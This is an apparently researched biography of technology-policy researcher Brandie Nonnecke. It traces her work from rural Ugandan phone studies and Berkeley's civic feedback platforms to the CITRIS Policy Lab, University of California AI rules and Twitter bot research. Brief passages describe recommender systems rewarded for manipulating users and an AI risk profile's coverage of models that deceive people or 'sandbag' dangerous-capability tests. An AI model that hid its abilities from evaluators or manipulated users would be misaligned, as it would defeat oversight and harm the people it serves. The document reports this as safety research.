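# Brandie Nonnecke: a professional biography, from communications research to Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab and AI policy advocacy

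## How did Brandie Nonnecke come to technology policy?

Brandie Nonnecke is an American technology-policy researcher who trained in design, journalism and mass communications. She is now senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Her staff page there, *Brandie Nonnecke*, lists her posts at the University of California, Berkeley, as former.

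Those Berkeley posts grew out of CITRIS, a research institute shared by the University of California's Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. The acronym stands for Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, though the official name also includes the words "Banatao Institute". CITRIS supports work on health, robotics, civic technology and infrastructure, according to a biography that the think tank New America published during Nonnecke's early years at the institute. Nonnecke arrived as a postdoctoral researcher after finishing her doctorate in 2013 and stayed for more than a decade.

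### From graphic design to telecommunications

Nonnecke earned a bachelor's degree in design and advertising at Iowa State University, then a master's in journalism and mass communication there. Karen Vo, who profiled her for the University of California, traces her interest in policy to a job she held at Iowa State as a designer for the Center for Sustainable Rural Livelihoods. The centre runs programmes in Kamuli District, one of the poorest areas of Uganda. While building its website, Nonnecke noticed that most people in Kamuli owned mobile phones, even though they had little access to electricity and walked far for clean water. Multinational companies were investing in telecommunications in a place with hardly any other infrastructure, and farmers paid to charge their phones on the district's one paved road. She told Vo that trying to understand this got her interested in telecom policy.

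Two papers from those years study the same phones. Their lead author, Brandie Martin, is very probably Nonnecke under an earlier surname, though this is an inference from matching details. Like Nonnecke, Martin went from Iowa State to a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, and she published in a journal that appears in Nonnecke's own biography. Vo also writes that a 2014 project brought Nonnecke "back" to Kamuli.

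Martin and Abbott interviewed 110 farmers for the earlier paper, *Development Calling* (2010), which put phone ownership at 42% of Kamuli's farm households, a little short of the "most" that Nonnecke remembers. For *Mobile Phones and Rural Livelihoods* (2011), they interviewed 90 phone owners, 50 women and 40 men, through an interpreter in June and July 2009. None of the households had electricity. Owners charged their batteries every three or four days, at a cost of about 20 US cents each time, in a district where the farmers earned roughly $61 a month. Just over half had owned a phone for two years or less. When asked why they had got one, 27% named only keeping up with family, 26% named only farming, and 47% named both.

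The farmers also devised their own uses for their phones. Some stored market prices in the calendar, some put an agricultural expert on speakerphone so a group could listen, and some photographed farming demonstrations. Women had owned their phones for an average of 2.4 years and men for 3.3, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). All 90 farmers belonged to farm groups run by a Ugandan aid organisation, Volunteer Efforts for Development Concerns (VEDCO), so they had more training and contacts than their neighbours, and the results may not apply to other phone owners in the district.

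A regulatory decision lay behind the phones that had puzzled Nonnecke when she was a web designer in Iowa. According to the same paper, Uganda's communications regulator opened the sector to private investment in 1996, partly to get service into rural areas, and the number of mobile subscribers rose from 776,200 in 2004 to more than 8.5 million in 2008.

Nonnecke received her doctorate from Penn State in 2013, in mass communications with an emphasis on telecommunications policy. Vo does not name the dissertation, but two articles from 2016 suggest where her interest had led. Both concern the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum in which governments, companies and civil-society groups discuss how to run the internet. Specialists call this arrangement "multistakeholder", and its critics ask whether the discussions change anything. *The transformative effects of multistakeholderism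 in Internet governance* (Nonnecke, 2016) examines that question in East Africa, whose forum was the first regional offshoot of the global one. In it, she noted that few researchers had studied what such forums achieve in developing countries. She also wrote *Multistakeholderism in Praxis* (2016), a survey of regional and national forums around the world, with Dmitry Epstein, another researcher of internet governance. They used documents, meeting transcripts and interviews with organisers to compare how the forums organise and fund themselves, who attends, what they discuss and what influence the meetings might have on wider debates.

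### The California Report Card

At Berkeley, Nonnecke became research and development manager of the CITRIS Data and Democracy Initiative. She worked with Camille Crittenden, then deputy director of CITRIS, and Ken Goldberg, the initiative's faculty director and a professor of industrial engineering and operations research. Their best-known project was the California Report Card of 2014, which they built with the office of Gavin Newsom, then the state's lieutenant governor. It combined citizen report cards, which the World Bank had used to gather opinions on public services, with Opinion Space, an earlier Berkeley website that displayed people's views as points on a map.

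A visitor began by grading the State of California, from A+ to F, on six issues: the rollout of the Affordable Care Act, the quality of public schools, the cost of state colleges, services for undocumented immigrants, marijuana law and same-sex marriage. After each grade, the screen showed the median grade from everyone so far. The visitor then entered an online "café", drawn as a table with mugs, each holding another participant's suggestion for an issue that deserved more attention. The visitor opened a mug, rated the issue's importance, graded the state's handling of it, and could then add a suggestion.

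The software placed each person's mug on the table according to the six grades they had given the state. It treated the grades as a list of six numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers along which people differ most. The top two combinations became the axes of the table, so mugs close together came from people who had graded the state alike.

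With hundreds of suggestions, the program also had to select which ones to show each visitor. *DevCAFE 1.0* (Nonnecke, Krishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes the rule for a later version of the platform. The program computes each suggestion's mean rating and its standard error, which measures how uncertain that mean is. It then picks suggestions at random but is more likely to pick those with a large standard error. Visitors therefore see ideas that have few ratings, and early favourites do not crowd out the rest.

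The program ranks ideas by g − 1.96 × SE(g), the lower bound of an approximate 95% confidence interval, so uncertainty lowers an idea's score. Suppose one idea averages 8.5 out of 10 with a standard error of 1.0, because few people have rated it, and another averages 7.8 with a standard error of 0.2. Their scores are about 6.5 and 7.4, so the second idea ranks higher despite its lower average.

This makes the café a recommender system, software that chooses what to show a person based on what that person and others have rated or done.

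Between January and June 2014, more than 9,000 people from all 58 California counties gave over 23,000 grades and suggested over 300 issues, according to the team's own account, the Civic Media Project's *The California Report Card Version 1.0*. Participants approved of the health-care rollout and had mixed feelings about the education system. Reason's *Democratic Accountability Made as Simple as an App* described the early grades as middling on all six issues. The platform stayed open, and Goldberg, Nonnecke and colleagues later reported over 22,000 participants in *The Collaborative Assessment and Feedback Engine (CAFE) (2009-2018)*. They put the total number of grades at over 40,000 in one passage and over 50,000 in another.

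In *Students* (2014), an op-ed for Berkeley's student newspaper, Nonnecke, Crittenden and Goldberg conceded that people who choose to take part are not a representative sample. To check the volunteers' grades, the team put the six questions to 611 people in a randomised survey. The mean grades differed by 3% on average, which is reassuring, but the comparison covered only the six set issues, so the results from the café still depend on the volunteers alone.

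The result that got attention came from the café, where participants kept raising disaster preparedness, which was not among the six issues. On 20 March 2014, within about two months of the launch, Newsom announced that he would make it a top priority. With his encouragement, CITRIS went on to build QuakeCAFE, a similar tool about earthquakes. This was a real response from an elected official, but Newsom was also a partner in the project. Government Technology's *California Report Card Already Leads to Action* calls him a co-developer. An official with no stake in the tool might have been slower to act.

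### DevCAFE in Uganda, Mexico and the Philippines

The team next adapted the café for aid projects and elections abroad and called it DevCAFE, short for Development Collaborative Assessment and Feedback Engine. It ran in a web browser and worked without an internet connection because a researcher could host the system on a laptop and upload the data later.

Nonnecke took the CAFE platform to Kamuli, Uganda, in June 2014. VEDCO, the organisation behind the farm groups, ran three Nutrition Education Centers there, which fed mothers and small children and taught health, farming and family planning. Nonnecke (2015) wrote in her project posts, *Assessing Family Planning Training in Uganda using CAFE Platform*, that the family-planning lessons had done little to change behaviour, and she wanted to find out why. Over four days, 137 women who had attended the lessons scored six statements from 0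 to 10 through a translator, who helped enter their replies. Three statements covered whether the woman had a say over household money, whether her husband supported family planning, and whether the couple discussed it openly. The other three covered whether she feared that the pill, the coil or the injection would make her permanently infertile.

Principal component analysis split the answers into a factor for autonomy at home and a factor for fear of contraceptives. Older women scored higher on autonomy (r = 0.198). Fear varied by centre and was lower at Naluwoli, the longest-running of the three (r = 0.254). Nonnecke and colleagues suggest that the older centre had earned the community's trust, which is plausible, though the study did not test it.

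Both relationships are weaker than the paper's wording implies. Age accounts for about 4% of the variation in autonomy (a correlation of 0.198), though the paper describes the link as strong. The reported p-values are both below 0.001, but an ordinary test with 137 people gives roughly 0.02 for age and 0.003 for the centre. The pattern probably holds, but with less certainty than the paper suggests.

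Unlike a normal survey, DevCAFE asks participants to rate one another's ideas, but this did not work in Kamuli. Too few of the women could read the suggestions, and the language barrier added to the problem. The researchers instead picked out common or new suggestions by hand. Women asked for their husbands to attend the lessons, for a well at the centre and for more centres closer to home. By the time the paper appeared in October 2015, the number of centres had grown from three to eight, the organisers had invested in wells, and one centre planned to try lessons that included men. Nonnecke and colleagues credit the feedback for these changes, but they had no comparison group. They also did not measure whether more women took up family planning, which had been the original hope.

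Nonnecke returned to Kamuli in July 2015 for a much smaller trial that this time included rating ideas. The new version was for people who could not read, and used pictures and spoken instructions in the local language. Forty women recorded their suggestions aloud, then listened to each other's recordings and rated them. The women still feared particular methods, and they wanted more frequent lessons to dispel local misconceptions.

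The team tested peer rating on a far larger scale in Mexico. With the university Tec de Monterrey and the National Electoral Institute, it launched México Participa in April 2015, ahead of that June's mid-term elections. The 4,518 participants gave 21,632 grades on matters such as schools, public safety and corruption, suggested 336 ideas and rated one another's ideas 19,077 times. Just over half rated at least one idea, but only 14% rated ten or more. The highest-rated ideas were about corruption, poor job prospects and distrust of politicians. Nonnecke and colleagues point out that team members in the United States who knew no Spanish could find the leading ideas from the ratings alone.

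The sample was unrepresentative, however. Mexico City and the state around it had 21% of the country's population but 45% of the participants, and most participants were between 18 and 34. Older people were less satisfied with the government, so a plain average of the grades would have been too high. The Mexican paper has no check comparable to California's survey of 611 people.

In the Philippines the platform was called Malasakit, Filipino for "to care", and collected ideas on how communities could prepare for typhoons and floods. In 2018 the team presented a second version, which applied the lesson about literacy from Kamuli by adding voice recognition and working with basic phones. Goldberg and colleagues closed the whole CAFE project that year.

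### The turn to platform governance

Alongside these projects, Nonnecke and Crittenden launched CITRIS Tech for Social Good, a programme that funded student-led work. Early on, students prototyped a flexible robot for use in disasters and worked on a social platform where refugees could find services and information. A Constellation Research biography from about 2018 lists Nonnecke as the programme's director.

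Nonnecke traces her next step to the Report Card. "I didn't realize it at the time," she told Vo, but the team had built a recommender system "just like Google and other platforms". Seeing how strongly such systems can influence behaviour drew her to platform governance, the public and private rules under which social media and other online platforms operate.

The comparison with Google is loose. The published selection rule favours ideas that need more ratings, without predicting what a particular visitor will like, whereas commercial platforms usually try to predict what will hold each user's attention. But the point about influence had a basis in the project. Showing people the median grade could shift their own grades towards it, and the team tracked how participants changed their grades after seeing it. Her colleagues even used the term in the title of a 2014 working paper on this effect,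 *Social Influence Bias in Recommender Systems*, by Krishnan, Goldberg and others. Nonnecke therefore had the material for a connection to the big platforms from the start, even if she made that connection only later.

The timing also fits her account. Her New America biography is mostly about civic participation and the Internet Governance Forum. By about 2018, her Constellation Research biography described her as studying propaganda and organised harassment on Twitter, and fairness and accountability in AI. Late that year, as her postdoc ended, she became the first director of the new CITRIS Policy Lab.

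## What did she found and direct at Berkeley?

CITRIS set up the Policy Lab so that its researchers could work directly with technology policymakers. According to Vo, the lab recruits experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and to brief bodies such as the California legislature and the US Congress. It also held events and published articles, op-eds and reports. Nonnecke thought CITRIS was a natural home for the lab because the institute already mixed disciplines, and she told Vo that technology policy is "multidisciplinary by necessity".

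### The CITRIS Policy Lab

As director, Nonnecke set the research agenda in consultation with two boards, according to CITRIS. One had outside experts from universities, companies, government and non-profit groups. CITRIS listed eleven professors on the other: seven from Berkeley, two from Davis and one each from Merced and Santa Cruz. They included Hany Farid, an expert on detecting manipulated images, Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, and Ken Goldberg, Nonnecke's colleague from the California Report Card.

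Most biographies call Nonnecke the lab's founding director. The lab's staff list names her as "Co-Founder and Director" and Camille Crittenden, who had also worked on the Report Card, as "Co-Founder". Crittenden also calls herself a co-founder in *Camille Crittenden*, her profile in TheBridge's directory of technology and policy leaders. Both women founded the lab and Nonnecke was its first director, so the two descriptions are compatible. But a biography from Nonnecke's time at Americans for Responsible Innovation describes her as the lab's founder without mentioning Crittenden.

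The lab is now called CITRIS Tech Policy. CITRIS lists its executive director, Crittenden, as the lab's director. The name probably changed in 2025, as CITRIS still used the old name in a news item that March but had switched to the new one by August. Since then the lab has added fellowships that place students in California state departments and a short graduate course, which ended with a day of discussions in Sacramento in February 2026.

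According to CITRIS, the lab under Nonnecke published a report in May 2022 with four recommendations on how the University of California could support broadband infrastructure. The lab also ran a fellowship with the Goldman School of Public Policy and the School of Information for people already working in government and industry. CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows* names 25 fellows for 2024–25. The help with drafting bills is harder to verify because Vo does not name the bills.

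### Briefings in Washington

In late February 2019, a few months after the lab opened, Nonnecke and Costas Spanos, then the director of CITRIS, spent two days in Washington. President Trump had just signed an executive order directing federal resources towards AI. According to CITRIS, the pair gave a briefing called "Harnessing the Power of AI" to nearly 50 congressional staffers and talked to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They also urged Congress to keep funding research that combines technical work on AI with the social sciences and humanities. CITRIS does this kind of research itself, so they were partly arguing for their own field.

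Nonnecke went back in November 2023 with several other University of California researchers, shortly after President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The group briefed members of Congress and the Senate Commerce Committee and spoke to the White House science office. Nonnecke also joined a roundtable with the people who drafted the order. She told Vo that the aim was to "cut through the hype" of headlines about robots replacing workers and give a more balanced view of the risks and benefits.

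She spoke at the roundtable after the president had signed the order, so her comments could affect only how the government carried it out or what it did next. Officials were willing to hear from her, but neither account of the visits names a law, budget or rule that changed as a result.

### Rules for AI at the University of California

Nonnecke's influence on the university's own use of AI is better documented. In August 2020 Michael Drake, the new president of the University of California, and Janet Napolitano, his predecessor, launched the UC Presidential Working Group on AI. Nonnecke chaired it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Alexander Bustamante, the university's chief compliance and audit officer. The group's *Recommendations to Guide the University of California's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) credits her in a note with leading its writing and design.

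The group had 32 members from all ten campuses and met monthly for a year. Four of the lab's eleven faculty advisers served on it, and Crittenden co-chaired one of its subcommittees. The group studied how the university used AI in its services, concentrating on health, human resources, campus policing and student life, and did not cover academic research on AI. The members learned from interviews and a survey of the campuses' technology chiefs that most of these tools came from outside companies, so they paid particular attention to how the university buys them.

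One of their examples was software that monitors students during online exams. Berkeley's business school used Honorlock, which collects data on a student's browsing and detects faces. The group warned that facial recognition in such software can fail to recognise students of colour, and that typing analysis can flag harmless behaviour related to a disability. It wanted instructors to tell students when they use these tools, and students to be able to challenge the results.

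The group proposed eight principles, including transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. The first was "appropriateness", which meant weighing benefits and risks before deciding whether to use AI at all. Organisations around the world had already produced at least 170 sets of AI principles, and the group openly drew on their common themes. Its more practical contribution was a set of four recommendations for putting the principles into effect:

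1. Build the principles into purchasing and oversight, and train procurement officers to recognise the risks of AI.
2. Create a council of faculty, staff and students on each campus, and coordinate the councils through the president's office.
3. Develop a shared method for assessing risk throughout a tool's working life.
4. List every tool that poses more than a moderate risk to individual rights in a public database on each campus.

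The group suggested that each database entry cover who developed the tool, what it is for, its limits and risks, and how a person can contest its decisions.

Drake adopted the principles and recommendations on 6 October 2021, according to the University of California. CITRIS's *UC adopts recommendations for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives the date as 18 October, which may be when the university announced the decision. McMillan, writing for the university's newsroom, called UC one of the first universities in the country to take such a step. When the group began work in 2020, Altridge, also of the newsroom, had suggested that its guidelines could influence standards worldwide. What followed inside the university is a better test of the group's work than that early hope.

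In May 2022 Drake created a standing AI Council to help carry out the principles. *UC AI Council*, an early member list from the CITRIS Policy Lab, names Nonnecke and Bustamante as co-chairs. Vo later described Nonnecke as a member, and the university now lists Alex Bui, a medical informatics researcher at UCLA, as co-chair with Bustamante.

The council's most visible progress was in training and risk assessment. The UC AI Council's *2023-2024 Annual Report* describes an introductory AI course, a guide to assessing risk in administrative uses, and a workshop for more than 200 senior administrators and developers of AI tools. According to the University of California's *Tools and Resources*, a 2025 version of the guide is still in use and includes questions for staff to ask suppliers. The university encourages staff to return to the guide throughout a tool's life, but presents it as an aid,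 not a requirement.

Progress on the public databases was slower. In March 2024 a council subcommittee surveyed employees and faculty about the AI they used, and received 264 responses. Half of the respondents said their unit used AI, and together they described 205 uses. The subcommittee flagged 57 survey entries as possibly "high impact", roughly meaning that the AI could significantly affect a person or the university's resources in a sensitive area such as admissions, hiring or medical care.

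The subcommittee did not have time to examine all 57, and some of those it did examine did not fit the definition. The UC AI Council's *Report of the Subcommittee on Transparency* (2024) notes that the survey's respondents were not a random sample and that some employees worried the council would use their answers to audit them. The results therefore cannot show how common AI was at the university. The subcommittee planned to write guidance on transparency the following year.

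Five years after Drake adopted the recommendations, the university's main list of AI resources includes a glossary, legal guidance and the risk guide, but no public database of tools, though individual campuses may keep their own. The University of California's *AI Governance and Transparency* still presents the eight principles, almost word for word, as the standard for university staff.

### The AI Policy Hub

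In March 2022 the Policy Lab and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity launched the AI Policy Hub to train graduate students in AI policy research. The center took part through its AI Security Initiative, according to CITRIS. Jessica Newman, who directs that initiative, ran the hub with Nonnecke, and Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman* confirms her title as co-director. Newman was already an affiliated scholar of the Policy Lab and had co-chaired the health subcommittee of the university's working group.

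Much of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) records a recommended grant of $600,000. Fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, practical training and introductions to policymakers, and presented their research at a public symposium. Nonnecke and Newman moderated the first symposium in April 2023.

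The hub chose six Berkeley graduate students a year for three years, 18 in all. Ten of them came from a single department, electrical engineering and computer sciences, though the hub described itself as interdisciplinary. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* shows that five of the six fellows in the 2023–24 group came from that department. The other eight fellows came from information studies, public policy, statistics, law and social welfare.

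One project from the first year was close to the interest that had drawn Nonnecke to platform governance. Micah Carroll, a computer science student, studied recommender systems designed to keep people engaged over the long term. Such a system can be rewarded for manipulating its users, because changing what they want may raise engagement more than serving their existing tastes.

Angela Jin, from the same department, worked on ways for defence lawyers to test the statistical software that prosecutors rely on for evidence. Cedric Whitney studied "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy in which a regulator makes a company delete models or algorithms built on data it should not have used. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *2022 Annual Report* describes all three projects. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, in the last group Jaiden Fairoze worked on cryptographic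 methods for checking where AI systems come from, and Audrey Mitchell, a law student, examined safeguards for using AI in legal proceedings.

The fellows' research is well documented, but its effect on policy is less clear. In March 2026 CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* credited them with helping to "embed technical defense into national policy", without naming the policy. It counted only three classes of fellows, the last of which had started in 2024, so the hub had apparently not taken on another since.

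### Our Better Web and TecHype

Nonnecke became director of another Berkeley programme, Our Better Web, in April 2022. It brought together the schools of journalism, law, information and public policy to study online harms such as disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. Its leaders included Farid, the law dean Erwin Chemerinsky, the journalism dean Geeta Anand and Napolitano, who had by then moved to Berkeley's Center for Security in Politics. According to CITRIS's *Our Better Web initiative launches at UC Berkeley*, the first projects, released before that year's midterm elections, included a study of how common harmful content was and an assessment of the laws that apply to it.

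The programme's products include a database, maintained by the Policy Lab, of all federal legislation that seeks to amend, repeal or reform Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They also include a spring 2022 journalism course in which graduate students investigated the law's role in the spread of false information and produced audio stories, including four-minute segments for National Public Radio. Two students, one from law and one from public policy, investigated Spanish-language disinformation, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Our Better Web*.

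Nonnecke was still on the programme's leadership team in October 2024, when CITRIS summarised her case for holding social media companies accountable for harm. One route she discussed was negligent product design law, which could apply to features that encourage dangerous behaviour.

Napolitano told Vo that Nonnecke was "insightful, responsive, fast and productive", and praised her for placing technology in its social context and then applying her technical skills to the wider problem. Napolitano had seen a good deal of policy work as head of the Department of Homeland Security and the University of California. But she was a close colleague speaking to a university publication, and her remarks are better evidence of how Nonnecke worked than of what the programme achieved.

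In 2023 Nonnecke launched TecHype, a video and podcast series meant to correct common misunderstandings about new technologies. CITRIS and the Goldman School supported it. Guests included Russell, her co-chair on the working group; Yoel Roth, former head of trust and safety at Twitter; and Alex Winter, who directed a documentary about YouTube. Her later biography calls the series "groundbreaking", but neither the biography nor Vo gives audience figures or other evidence of its reach.

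Nonnecke told Vo that the CITRIS project she was proudest of was a pair of pointe shoes that made music as she moved. She had trained as a ballet dancer, and she fitted the shoes with motion sensors with help from the institute's workshop. She used ChatGPT to help tidy up the code.

### Posts at the Goldman School and Berkeley Law

Nonnecke was also an associate research professor at the Goldman School of Public Policy, where she directed the Tech Policy Initiative. The school ran the initiative with CITRIS to strengthen teaching and research in tech policy. At Berkeley Law, she was a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. She led the center's project on AI, platforms and society, according to a speaker biography on Meetup.

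None of these biographies gives a starting date for either post. The working group's report of October 2021 lists her only as director of the Policy Lab, but this is weak evidence that the other posts came later, because the report gives most members a single title. The early list of AI Council members, from May 2022 or later, includes both posts. Vo still described them as current some time after the Washington visit of November 2023. The biography from her time at Americans for Responsible Innovation puts both in the past tense.

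## What research, fellowships and honours did she add to these posts?

Nonnecke published steadily while she ran the Policy Lab, nearly always with co-authors. She wrote first about political bots on Twitter, then about who may study platforms' data, and by 2023 was also writing guidance for companies that build large AI models.

### Bots and harassment on Twitter

Before the November 2018 US midterm elections, Nonnecke and her colleagues collected tweets about abortion and immigration. They wanted to know what bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software) were doing in those debates.

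For *Women's Reproductive Rights* (2019), a paper on abortion, Nonnecke, Martin del Campo and colleagues gathered over 1.7 million tweets from 463,261 accounts between 27 August and 7 September 2018, around the first Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. There were too many tweets to read, so they mapped which accounts mentioned which and kept the 836 with high "betweenness centrality", a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. They ran these accounts through Botometer, an Indiana University program that uses more than 1,000 features of an account to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it is to be run by software. They counted the 137 accounts that scored at least 0.6 as bots.

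The ten most central bots, five on each side of the debate, had sent 872 tweets. Two people read each tweet and marked whether it was harassing or politically divisive, and they agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was about 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). The counts for the individual accounts add up as follows:

| Accounts | Tweets | Harassing | Politically divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pro-choice bots | 727 | 48 (7%) | 142 (20%) |
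| Five pro-life bots | 145 | 55 (38%) | 39 (27%) |

Nonnecke and colleagues conclude that pro-life bots were more likely to harass and pro-choice bots more likely to be divisive. The claim about harassment fits the counts, although one account sent 29 of the 55 harassing pro-life tweets. The claim about divisiveness doesn't fit, because a larger share of the pro-life tweets was divisive. The pro-choice bots sent more divisive tweets in total because they tweeted five times as much.

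The team also found two prominent disinformation campaigns, both about Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. One used a misleading quotation to suggest that its founder, Margaret Sanger, wanted to exterminate Black Americans. The other alleged that the organisation sells fetal tissue for profit. The team called all these results preliminary. It did not code tweets from human accounts, so it could not say whether the bots behaved worse than people.

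*Harass, mislead, & polarize* (2021) applied a similar method to immigration. Nonnecke wrote it with Camille Crittenden, the journalists Gisela Perez de Acha and Annette Choi, and three researchers at Tec de Monterrey, her partner in the México Participa project. They collected 674,603 tweets from 146,460 accounts between 22 October and 2 November 2018, as a migrant caravan moved towards the US border. This time they looked for influence in the retweet network, and the ten most influential bots all opposed immigration. Of the bots' 578 distinct tweets, 347 contained harassing language and 304 vilified Democrats. Another 23 tweets, which users shared over 9,000 times, spread the false story that Democrats and the financier George Soros were paying for the caravan or registering its members to vote.

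The one-sided result may be partly due to how the team collected the tweets. It searched for 22 trending hashtags, which opponents of immigration may have used more. The harassment figures also can't be compared with those for abortion, because the later study defined harassment more narrowly and counted repeated tweets only once.

Both studies rely on Botometer, which misses some bots and flags some real people, so some of the "bots" may have been passionate people. The earlier paper named the accounts. For the later one, the team checked every flagged account by hand and left out the names. The team also recommended that Twitter label automated accounts and explain how it identifies them.

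The immigration study had been cited only seven times by January 2025, according to Tecnológico de Monterrey's *CitationCount for Harass, mislead, & polarize*. CITRIS's *Misinformation Spreading About Abortion Ban* links the abortion study to a BuzzFeed story on misleading claims about abortion bans. The CITRIS piece describes the story only as "consistent with" the lab's research, so it is unclear whether BuzzFeed used the study.

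### Access to the platforms' data

Nonnecke could do these studies because Twitter let outsiders download tweets through its application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data from one another. Few large platforms gave as much access, so Twitter became the usual source for research on online behaviour. The APIs did not show what users saw, so a researcher could count a bot's retweets without knowing how many people had read them. Twitter has since withdrawn the special access it gave academics.

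Specialists call the wider problem researcher data access, meaning the ability of outside researchers to get data from online platforms to study the platforms' effects. Platforms have reasons to be careful, since the data can expose people's private lives and dishonest users can exploit it. But if a company alone decides who may study it, it can also refuse researchers whose questions it doesn't like.

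Nonnecke's first answer was the Public Interest Research Alliance, a proposed coalition of universities, companies, governments, civil-society groups, intergovernmental organisations and members of the public. The plan appears in the Public Interest Research Alliance's *PIRA Principles & Operational Guides* (2019), which sets out four draft principles:

- all these groups should share in running the alliance;
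- members should account publicly for their decisions;
- platforms and researchers should both act responsibly towards the people whose data they handle;
- members should protect the data's privacy, security and integrity.

Under the draft, a platform would publish what data it offers and how it chooses who receives it. A researcher would have to pass an ethics review before getting any data. Difficult cases would go to a panel of three to five people with no significant conflict of interest, who would weigh the research against the rights of the people in the data. The platform could read the results before publication but not block them. Each year, members would assess their own compliance, independent assessors would check the assessments, and the alliance would publish the outcome.

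The draft also lists technical safeguards. With secure multiparty computation, for instance, two platforms could find out whether they had both removed the same terrorist video without showing each other their files. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise to results so that they come out almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. For two datasets that differ by one person, the probability of any given result may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The draft overstates this protection as a guarantee that nothing specific to an individual gets out, when the method only limits how much does.

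The design resembles the Internet Governance Forum, which Nonnecke had studied earlier, and has the same weakness, since the alliance could not compel a platform to join or share anything. Two Facebook employees were among its advisers, but advising on a draft did not commit Facebook to anything.

The alliance may never have got going. The draft planned a launch for spring 2020, but there is no sign that it happened. The CITRIS Policy Lab's undated page on the alliance has only draft principles and an invitation for organisations to become "inaugural members". In an undated biography, the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, calls Nonnecke the alliance's founder and describes it as an existing coalition. The documents show only that she founded a project that produced a detailed draft.

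By 2022 she was arguing that the law should compel platforms to share data. Nonnecke and Carlton (2022), in *EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data*, a three-page policy article in *Science*, examined proposed laws. Camille Carlton was then communications manager at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke discusses demand for data transparency in Science article*. They wrote in the opening passage, which the Social Science Research Council carried as a news item, that platforms have few legal duties to share data and possibly stronger business reasons not to. Without binding rules on what they can share and how to protect privacy, the companies were unlikely to release enough for serious research or public oversight. This is a considerable change from the alliance, which had relied on companies volunteering.

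The European law they discussed, the Digital Services Act, has since come into force. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to give researchers certain data, as Research Professional News' *EU prising open big tech's data for researchers promises discoveries around online risks* explained shortly before the rules took full effect. Their article commented on bills that legislators had already written, so the law's passage is not evidence that the article influenced it.

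In November 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute complained in *Better Access* (2025) that platforms were still restricting researchers' access to public data while companies made money from the same data through advertising, data brokers and AI training. The institute proposed a baseline framework for access to posts and other publicly visible information. Its working group came from research, civil society and journalism, whereas Nonnecke's alliance would have given the platforms seats as well.

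According to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Reports & Publications*, Nonnecke also joined a group of technologists who filed an amicus brief (a submission from outsiders to a case) in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The Supreme Court case concerned whether Section 230, the law her lab tracked for Our Better Web, protects a platform when its software recommends harmful content. The court decided the case in 2023 without answering that question.

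### A risk profile for general-purpose AI

Nonnecke's main publication on AI safety is the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Policy Lab's partner in the AI Policy Hub. It covers models that people can use for many different tasks, such as large language models. Version 1.0 came out in 2023, and the current edition appears to be Version 1.1 of January 2025 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Nonnecke is the third of that edition's eight authors, after Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, her co-director at the hub.

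The document builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. NIST wrote that voluntary framework for AI of every kind and divided the work into four functions, each with numbered subcategories. A "profile" adapts the general framework to a particular use. Barrett and colleagues go through NIST's subcategories, add guidance for developers of the largest models, and mark some steps as the minimum they expect:

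| NIST function | What it covers | Main steps for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Take on the risk tasks that the developer is best placed to do; report risks to users, regulators and companies that build on the model |
| Map | Identifying risks in context | Foresee likely uses and misuses; ask whether the model could cause catastrophic harm; set limits on acceptable risk |
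| Measure | Testing and tracking | Have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities; keep track of risks that no one can yet measure |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks | Use the results in decisions to proceed or stop; scale up gradually, release in stages and bring in independent auditors |

The extra guidance is most useful where general-purpose models differ from ordinary software. NIST asks organisations to have a way of switching off an AI system that doesn't work as intended. That is little help to a developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan a downloadable release to go through a staged release first. They acknowledge that openness has benefits, including outside scrutiny, but argue that developers can often provide these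 in other ways or by releasing smaller models openly.

Responsibility is divided on similar grounds, so each company should handle the risks for which it has the better information or skills. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, for example, cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and the developer cannot foresee every clinic that will use the chatbot. Under this division, most of the expensive work falls to the few developers of large models, and the authors expect the cost to companies further down the chain to be small.

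Version 1.1 added material on models that deceive or manipulate people, on protecting model weights from theft, and on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test for dangerous capabilities. It also included actions from NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024. The authors largely deferred coverage of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Berkeley published a separate profile for agents in February 2026, and PPC Land (2026) does not list Nonnecke among that profile's authors.

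The guidance is voluntary, and developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same step and accept very different risks. It also draws partly on what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing, and Barrett and colleagues concede that good practice in the field is still new. Organisations that build large models commented on drafts, but they do not necessarily follow the advice.

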